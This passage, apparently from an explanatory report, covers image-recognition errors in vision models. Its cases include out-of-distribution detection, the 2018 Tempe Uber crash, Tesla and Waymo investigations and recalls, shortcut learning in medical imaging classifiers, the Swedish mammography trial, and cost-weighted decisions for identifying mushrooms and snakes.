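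Caption-trained models offer a way round the problem, since a developer can give them extra names. The program compares the picture with the 1,000 listed names and with a second list of things that are not in ImageNet, and rejects it if too much of the similarity falls on the second list. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several second lists with SigLIP 2:

- With no second list, it wrongly accepted 71.8% of the near misses.
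- With general nouns chosen to be unlike ImageNet's categories, it accepted 68.9%.
- With about 20 close relatives of each category, suggested by a language model, it accepted 51.3%.
- With the correct names of the objects in the test, it accepted 6.0%.

The last result shows that the embeddings contain most of the information needed to tell these objects apart, although the method isn't usable in practice because it requires knowing the answers. Someone who knows which lookalikes are common in a particular place could supply their names and probably get much better results than with a general list.

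Another approach is to tune a detector on sample pictures of objects outside the classifier's categories. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, found that this mostly teaches the detector to recognise the sample collection. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random outside picture as stranger than a random picture from the listed categories, where 50% is guessing. On ImageNet, a detector tuned on the embeddings scored 98.9% when the tuning and test pictures came from the same outside collections, but 91.7% when the test collection was new. A method with no tuning scored 89.1%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the tuned detector fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the untuned method's 80.8%. Adjusting a single number on a separate collection did not cause such a drop.

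### New kinds of a familiar thing

An object can also belong to one of a model's categories but be of a type that was missing from the training pictures, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to sort pictures of 383 subtypes into 25 broad categories, including "dog" and "fungus", then tested the networks on 3,872 other subtypes of the same categories.

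A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. When blur, noise or similar damage to familiar pictures caused the same loss of accuracy, confidence fell by 18.6 points, compared with 10.8 for the new subtypes. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar fungus is therefore more likely to produce a confident mistake than a blurred photograph of a familiar one.

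The usual corrections helped little. Temperature scaling on familiar subtypes reduced the calibration error on new ones only from 21.7 points to 17.8. Maximum probability and energy ranked a new subtype as more unusual than a familiar one about 72% and 71% of the time, respectively. Embedding distance did so 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing, probably because a network trained only on broad categories gives all the subtypes of a category similar embeddings.

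Variety in the training data made more difference. Networks stayed fairly well calibrated on categories with many subtypes in training, such as "dog" with 117, but became very overconfident on those with few. The effect also appeared when Su and colleagues increased the number of subtypes but kept the number of pictures the same. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories cut the increase in calibration error from 19.2 points to 12.8 and raised the embedding-distance result from 45% to 75%. The main experiments used networks trained from scratch, so the largest pretrained encoders may do better still, but Su and colleagues did not test them.

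### Confidence in caption-trained models

Studies disagree on whether caption-trained models are well calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, but *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found CLIP models overconfident and models trained on labels slightly underconfident. The later study used newer convolutional networks for comparison and attributed the difference more to training data and method than to network design.

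For abstention, it matters more whether wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small CLIP model. On ImageNet, a random wrong answer had lower confidence than a random right one 80.7% of the time. A threshold that kept 95% of the right answers also kept 71% of the wrong ones. On satellite images, the wrong answer had lower confidence only 63.3% of the time.

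CLIP's confidence comes from comparing an image with text. Lin and colleagues added a comparison with other images. For each category, they used labelled images to work out where its embeddings usually lie and how much they vary, then lowered the confidence of answers whose embeddings were unusual for the chosen category. The ranking score rose to 87.5% on ImageNet and 96.4% on satellite images, and the share of wrong ImageNet answers above the threshold fell from 71% to 55%. In a test with a related CLIP model, ten labelled images per category were enough to beat the other methods, although needing any labelled images makes the method less convenient than ordinary zero-shot classification.

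The improvement disappeared when the photographs differed greatly from ordinary ImageNet. On the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, the new measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one 68.8% of the time, compared with 76.1% for CLIP's ordinary confidence. The labelled pictures came from ordinary ImageNet, so the measure treated unusual photographs as likely errors whether or not CLIP had named the object correctly.

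## What do road vehicles show about recognition errors?

Misclassifying an object on the road does the most harm when the rest of the driving software depends on the classification. In a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car's sensors detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing her category and did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Investigators have since examined cars that drove into fog, gates and closed lanes. Some of those cases involve recognition errors, while others involve poor decisions about objects the car had detected.

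### From a name to the brakes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined the Tempe car in detail. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software, which Uber was testing, turned sensor readings into driving:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar detected objects. Radar sends out radio waves and lidar sends out laser light, and both measure distance from the time the signal takes to return.
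2. The software tracked each object and calculated its speed and direction.
3. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
4. It predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its category. A vehicle's goal, for example, was to follow its lane.
5. If that path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or steering.

A road contains thousands of kinds of object, but this list has only four entries. Four are enough for most driving because the software needs to predict how an object will move, and a taxi and a delivery van move in much the same way. Unlike an ImageNet classifier, the system had an "other" category for everything else, so it had a valid answer for a mattress or a loose horse.

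Classifying an object as "other" was dangerous because Uber's software gave such objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It did not count them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with an operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car recorded these categories and predictions:

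| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
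| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Each time the software changed the object's category, it ignored the object's earlier positions. With no record of movement, it usually predicted that the object would stay still. When a category lasted long enough for the software to record new positions, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Neither prediction matched a person walking steadily across the road. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have covered about seven metres in those 5.6 seconds, a movement that is easy to detect if the software keeps her earlier positions.

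Correct classification might not have been enough either. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a marked crossing. It could still predict a crossing from their movement, but only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians.

The car had enough room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres from the point of impact. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop from 44.8 miles per hour. It was only about 22 metres away when the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact.

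### Why the car did not brake

Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres caused by false alarms. The operator got no alert during that second.

When the second ended, the software calculated that the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision. By design, it then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually instead of braking as hard as possible to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

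The car had Volvo's own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

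The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again one second before. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

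Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its category changes, to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere, and to brake at once in an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. That version improved both classification and the later steps, so the simulation does not show which change mattered most.

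### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras, and the driver must be ready to take over. In mid-2021, when Tesla began to drop radar, it added software to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. This is a form of abstention, and it works only if the warning gives the driver enough time to react.

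The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In some of these crashes, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

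Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that a later update might have affected three of them. NHTSA also suspected it was missing some crashes because of gaps in how Tesla labelled its data.

These findings concern particular crashes, and NHTSA has not ruled that the system is defective. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported that the agency had found the system fails to warn drivers, but the agency itself wrote that the data "raise concerns". NHTSA moved the case, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall.

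In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) still called the fault an "alleged defect". The agency asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The investigation appeared to still be open in early December.

The nine crashes show how the warning can fail, but estimating how often it fails would require knowing how many miles the system drives in such conditions. Human drivers also crash in fog.

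### Gates, chains and closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with no human driver to take over. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating problems with the cars, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and mentions 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone.

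Waymo attributed the collisions to how its automated driving system (ADS) detected the barriers "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection", so they can't all count as recognition errors. The whole fleet had new software by 26 December 2024, and The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed the case in July 2025.

Errors at closed motorway lanes have been harder to fix. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a slip road and drove into construction zones. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated all its driverless cars by the end of June.

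Waymo cars entered closed lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix in late November. A closed lane is hard for a system that classifies objects one by one, because the system can recognise every cone and still fail to recognise that together they mark a closed lane.

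### When the car detects the object but decides badly

Other Waymo recalls involved prediction or decisions:

- **A towed vehicle.** The software could predict its movement wrongly, according to NHTSA. Waymo had updated the affected cars by January 2024.
- **A utility pole.** In May 2024 a car hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley, as Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* records. The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* explains that the software had underrated the harm of hitting one.
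- **School buses.** Cars stopped for a bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began checking whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it.
- **Flooded roads.** Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a flooded lane and slowed down but did not stop. In May 2026 NHTSA recorded only a temporary remedy, which was to restrict driving in bad weather and update the maps.

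A more accurate classifier would probably have prevented few of these errors. Counting them as recognition failures would exaggerate how often the cars misidentify things, but leaving them out would understate the risk to people nearby.

### Naming every pixel outdoors

Recognition is improving, including on rough ground without lanes or kerbs. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came second in a contest to label each pixel of outdoor scenes with one of 56 categories. The images came from four camera platforms used in field robotics.

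The contest measures overlap, not the share of correct pixels:

overlap score = pixels in both the predicted and true regions ÷ pixels in either region

If an obstacle covers 100 pixels and the model marks 100 pixels, 80 of them correctly, the two regions together cover 120 pixels. The score is then 80 ÷ 120, or 67%. The contest averages this score over the 56 categories and over 11 broader groups, then takes the mean of the two averages.

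A DINOv3 encoder with 840 million parameters, previously trained on unlabeled images, scored 74.7% on the validation images. SwinV2-Giant, with 3 billion parameters and previously trained using ImageNet labels, scored 66.1%. Both used the same layers for drawing the regions and a similar training recipe.

Size does not explain the gap of nearly nine points, but training without labels may not be the only cause, because the two encoders also differ in design. Six more closely matched encoders, each with about 300 million parameters, scored between 63.6% and 68.3%. The two best were trained on images alone, but the better of them scored only 1.5 points higher than the best encoder trained with captions. None of the six was trained mainly on category labels. Replacing the layers that draw the regions lowered the large DINOv3 model's score by 4.7 points, about the same as the difference between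 the best and worst of the six.

A high score in this contest is also weak evidence about how a model handles unknown obstacles, because the score measures how well the model finds the listed categories. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag objects outside those categories from the image alone, and it is least reliable for objects that resemble a listed category.

### Stopping for things without a name

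Lidar and radar can avoid this problem because they can measure that something is 30 metres ahead without identifying it. A car that slows for any solid object in its path does not need to distinguish a mattress from a boulder. In Tempe, radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, while she became visible in the camera recordings only about two seconds before. But the car had lidar, radar and cameras and still hit her, so extra sensors help only if the rest of the driving system acts on what they detect.

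Braking too readily can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes for every plastic bag may be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although needless braking may not have caused these collisions. After Uber stopped holding back emergency braking, it reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

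The evidence on needless braking at higher speeds is mixed. NHTSA investigated unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas for four years and closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Recalls do not show whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, a figure Rivers quotes alongside the recalls. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo also cited its own comparisons for crashes with any reported injury and for crashes that set off an airbag.

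If the figure is right, the cars' recognition errors cause far less harm than human mistakes do. But the figure comes from the company, and it depends on comparing the cars with people driving on similar roads. Serious crashes are also rare, so chance can affect the result. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had two. That is a 95% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 99%. Deaths are rarer still, so showing a difference in them takes many more miles.

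Cars with a low crash rate can also have a serious fault in one situation. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in the autumn without causing a collision, so these incidents don't raise its crash rate. California's regulator still judged the cars an imminent hazard because people were working in some of the zones they entered.

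## What do medical uses show about recognition errors?

Several medical image classifiers have done well at the hospitals that supplied their training images and worse elsewhere. In two well-documented cases, the classifiers had partly learned to recognise where an image came from instead of the disease. Other systems had trouble in clinics too bright for clear eye photographs, or with skin unlike that in their training photographs. In a Swedish breast screening trial, AI helped find more cancers in routine care, with at least one radiologist still reading every image.

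### From everyday photographs to scans

Few hospitals have millions of labelled scans, so developers often start with an encoder trained on everyday photographs. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) took a network pretrained on ImageNet, gave it a new scoring layer for 15 chest conditions, and fine-tuned it on X-rays.

*Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) measured how much pretraining on ImageNet helps. Compared with training from scratch, pretraining raised the network's accuracy from 83.2% to 90.4% on small patches of lymph-node tissue and from 29.1% to 86.3% on photographs of aircraft. The aircraft set had far fewer training images, and aircraft look more like ImageNet's pictures than tissue does. The smaller gain on tissue fits the limited benefits that *SciLT* found for medical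 images.

Developers who reuse these networks often shrink X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels to fit them. This can erase small signs of disease while leaving clues about the hospital intact.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested them on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, but only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

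The study's main measure was AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that the classifier gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. The classifier trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Much of the AUC of 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the others came from the NIH. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia X-ray and one other, in which the pneumonia X-ray is ranked higher. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, orders 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of the pairs correctly. Another 25% of pairs come from a single hospital, where the rule is right half the time, so its AUC is about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this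 rule on the test images.

Within each hospital, where this trick doesn't help, the classifier's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its AUC in Indiana was no worse, at 0.815, so the pooled test had exaggerated how well it recognised pneumonia. Classifiers trained at a single hospital did lose accuracy at the other one, with AUC falling from 0.802 to 0.717 for the Mount Sinai classifier and from 0.750 to 0.695 for the NIH classifier.

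To test the cause, the team built training sets of equal size in which only the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals differed:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Whenever knowing which hospital an image came from helped predict the disease, the score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its individual figures are imprecise, but a shortcut would produce this pattern.

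A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right helped, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, any one of about 36, on average, was enough to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Even a classifier built for one hospital can therefore learn to predict pneumonia from where the X-ray was taken.

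At a threshold that detected 38 of Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, the classifier also raised false alarms on 77% of the X-rays without pneumonia.

### COVID-19 detectors and the letters on the film

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues recreated this setup with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

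The detectors performed well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks lost as much. Differences in labelling did not explain the drop, because it remained when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

Heat maps showing which pixels affected the answer often highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. The team tested these clues by editing images:

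- They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size typically had far less effect.
- They moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images. The predicted odds rose about 700-fold.

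Training only on Spanish images did not solve the problem, even though the positive and negative cases came from the same region. The negative cases came from one hospital and the positive cases from several, over different periods.

A test at a new hospital can also miss a shortcut that still works there. The team's networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either might correlate with COVID-19 there too. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of disease. That estimate is less certain than the measured drop because they did not establish how much the detectors used sex or beam direction.

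Later work supports the emphasis on how people collect the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative cases in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but found neither difference in three collections that medical professionals had assembled.

### Newer scanners' results at new hospitals

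Large losses are not inevitable. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six studies published from 2022 to 2025, including these three:

| Task | At the training hospitals | At other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Telling COVID-19, influenza and normal lungs apart on CT | AUC 0.91 | AUC 0.90 |
| Finding significant prostate cancer on MRI | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.91 |
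| Classifying possible bone metastases on CT | 92.3% accuracy | 91.1% accuracy |

The prostate system had a sensitivity of 95% elsewhere and a specificity of 67%, so it still flagged a third of the men without significant cancer. Six studies are also too few to show what is typical, and developers may be less likely to publish bad results.

A classifier can perform worse on a different set of patients even within the same hospital. In Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year past the first, so the patients or the disease may have changed.

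### Tissue slides from another laboratory

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which changes a slide's colour and texture. In Camelyon17, the tissue-slide test in the WILDS benchmark, a classifier must decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals and the test patches from another.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy at the training hospitals and 78.3% at the new one, so the error rate rose from about 5% to 22%. Two methods designed to counter shortcuts had only about 66% accuracy at the new hospital.

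Their alternative learns what slides of each category look like. It adds noise to a slide and predicts that noise twice, once given the category "tumour" and once given "no tumour", then picks the category with the smaller prediction error. Because the model has to account for the whole picture, it can't stop learning once it has found a stain that predicts the category. It reached 98.3% at the training hospitals and 90.8% at the new one. Results on this test vary a lot between training runs. All these models were trained from scratch, so a pretrained encoder might narrow the gap.

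### Darker skin and rare diagnoses

Skin classifiers have a similar problem with dark skin. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested three of them on 656 photographs with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The best classifier's AUC for separating malignant from benign conditions was 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.57 on the darkest, where guessing would score 0.5. Fine-tuning on the new photographs closed the gap, so the networks could learn the relevant signs from suitable examples.

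A classifier that is equally accurate across skin tones may still not lead to equal care. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors to diagnose photographs. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Suggestions from a classifier designed to work equally well across skin tones made both groups more accurate, but widened the gap between light and dark skin for primary-care doctors.

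Errors on rare conditions are harder to fix with more photographs, because there are so many rare conditions. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, built a classifier around 26 conditions that make up about 80% of the skin cases in primary care. Its first choice was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for dermatologists. But a classifier limited to those 26 names will misdiagnose the other 20% or so of cases unless it abstains.

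### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Abstention can also cause problems. Google built a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and tried it in 11 clinics in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the work there and interviewed nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

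The system sensibly rejected photographs that were too poor to grade reliably. But many clinics could not darken the room properly, and 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months failed the check. Nurses had to retake photographs or refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean another day off work. Slow internet connections added to the queues. Accuracy measured on clear photographs does not account for these patients, who left without the quick result they came for.

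The classifier itself did well in a later study. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*. Sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4% and specificity was 95.4%.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening provides much stronger evidence of benefit. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, a classifier sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

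| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The case counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which presents the 12% fall in cancers between screenings as an effect of AI. The fall was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The trial did meet the goal its team had set beforehand, which was to rule out an increase of 20% or more.

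Sensitivity here is the share of all recorded cancers that screening found (338 of 420 with AI). Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, so overdiagnosis is less likely to explain the whole gain. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

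### What the trial's design added

Random assignment made the two groups comparable. Women in both went through the same screening programme, so a classifier could not get better results by recognising a clinic or machine, as it could in Zech and colleagues' pooled test. The trial also followed the women for two years to find missed cancers, instead of relying only on what someone had written about the original image.

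The training data were also broader, with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Variety alone does not remove shortcuts, since the early COVID-19 collections also drew on many places. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* advises that every hospital supply both positive and negative cases, so that a model cannot infer the diagnosis from the hospital alone.

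In Sweden the AI also affected who read an image, but a radiologist always made the decision. The Thai nurses had no specialist with them when the system rejected a photograph. However, human readers are an imperfect safeguard. Sánchez describes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In Sweden, if the classifier rated an image with a cancer as low-risk, only one person read the image instead of two.

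The trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and it did not record ethnicity, so it can't rule out the gaps between sites and between patient groups found elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes two other prospective studies with favourable results. In one, a radiologist with AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. In the other, in Korea, where a single radiologist reads each image, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women.

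A larger test began in England in November 2026. It should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026) reports that at least one radiologist will still read every image at the 30 test sites.

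## What happens when the object sought is rare or dangerous?

When one mistake does far more harm than another, it can be wrong to act on the most probable category. For example, a mushroom with a 95% chance of being edible is still not worth eating. Tests of mushroom and snake apps show this problem in practice. Rarity causes a separate problem. If guns hardly ever appear on a camera, most alarms from even a very accurate gun detector will be false. In Maryland, police handcuffed four teenagers after a gun detector reacted to one of them holding a bag of crisps.

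### Choosing the least costly action

A classifier supplies probabilities, and someone still has to decide what to do with them. The standard rule is to work out the expected cost of each action and choose the lowest:

expected cost of an action = sum over possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × cost of the action in that outcome)

Suppose an app gives a mushroom a 95% probability of being edible, and that eating a poisonous mushroom is 100 times as bad as throwing away an edible one.

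| Action | Cost if edible (95%) | Cost if poisonous (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat it | 0 | 100 | 5.00 |
| Throw it away | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

Eating the mushroom carries over five times the expected loss of throwing it away, so the forager should throw it away, even though "edible" is by far the more probable answer. Eating has the lower expected loss only when the probability of "edible" exceeds 100 ÷ 101, or about 99%. A loss of 100 is low for eating a death cap, which can cause irreversible organ failure. If the loss is 10,000, the threshold rises to 99.99%.

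Besides eating a mushroom or discarding it, there is often a third option, such as showing it to an expert. Suppose eating a poisonous mushroom is assigned a loss of 100, discarding an edible one a loss of 1, and consulting the expert a loss of 0.5. If the expert is always right, consulting them is the best choice when the probability that the mushroom is edible is between 50% and 99.5%.

The rule uses the total probability of harm, which can be high even when the top answer is harmless. A classifier might give 40% to one edible species and 30% to each of two poisonous ones. Its top answer is edible, but the mushroom has a 60% chance of being poisonous. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If only 95% of the mushrooms an app labels "99.9% edible" are edible, a forager who follows the rule will still eat them.

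### Contests that penalise dangerous confusions

Two recurring contests in species recognition, FungiCLEF and SnakeCLEF, have penalized some errors more heavily than others. *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (2024) describes an entry to the 2024 FungiCLEF, whose training set covered about 1,600 species. One of that contest's scores used a penalty of 100 for calling a poisonous species edible and 1 for calling an edible species poisonous.

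SnakeCLEF 2023 covered nearly 1,800 species and used a gentler scale:

| Mistake | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One harmless species for another | 1 |
| A harmless species for a venomous one | 2 |
| One venomous species for another | 2 |
| A venomous species for a harmless one | 5 |

These penalties can distinguish between classifiers with the same accuracy. The two imaginary snake classifiers were both 95% accurate, but the one whose mistakes were all between harmless species gets a total penalty of 50. The one that called 45 vipers harmless gets 45 × 5 + 5 = 230, if its other five mistakes were between harmless species.

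How heavily to penalise each kind of error is a judgement, and the two contests' penalties differ widely. Under FungiCLEF's penalties, a classifier should call a mushroom edible only if the probability that it is edible is above 99%. Under SnakeCLEF's penalties of 5 and 2, the threshold for calling a snake harmless is only about 71%. That may be reasonable for ranking contest entries, but it is too low for deciding whether to pick up a snake.

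FungiCLEF then changed its task to focus on species with very few training pictures. According to *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (2025), such rare or poorly recorded species account for about 20% of all confirmed observations. *Transfer Learning and Mixup for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Fungi Classification* (2025) reports that the 2025 contest used top-5 accuracy, which ignores whether a species is poisonous. A model shown a deadly species earns full credit even if it ranks that species fifth, behind four edible ones.

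### Phone apps and poisonous mushrooms

Phone apps have performed poorly in published tests. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* tested three apps on 78 specimens in 2023. The table gives the share each app identified correctly.

| App | All specimens | Poisonous specimens | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
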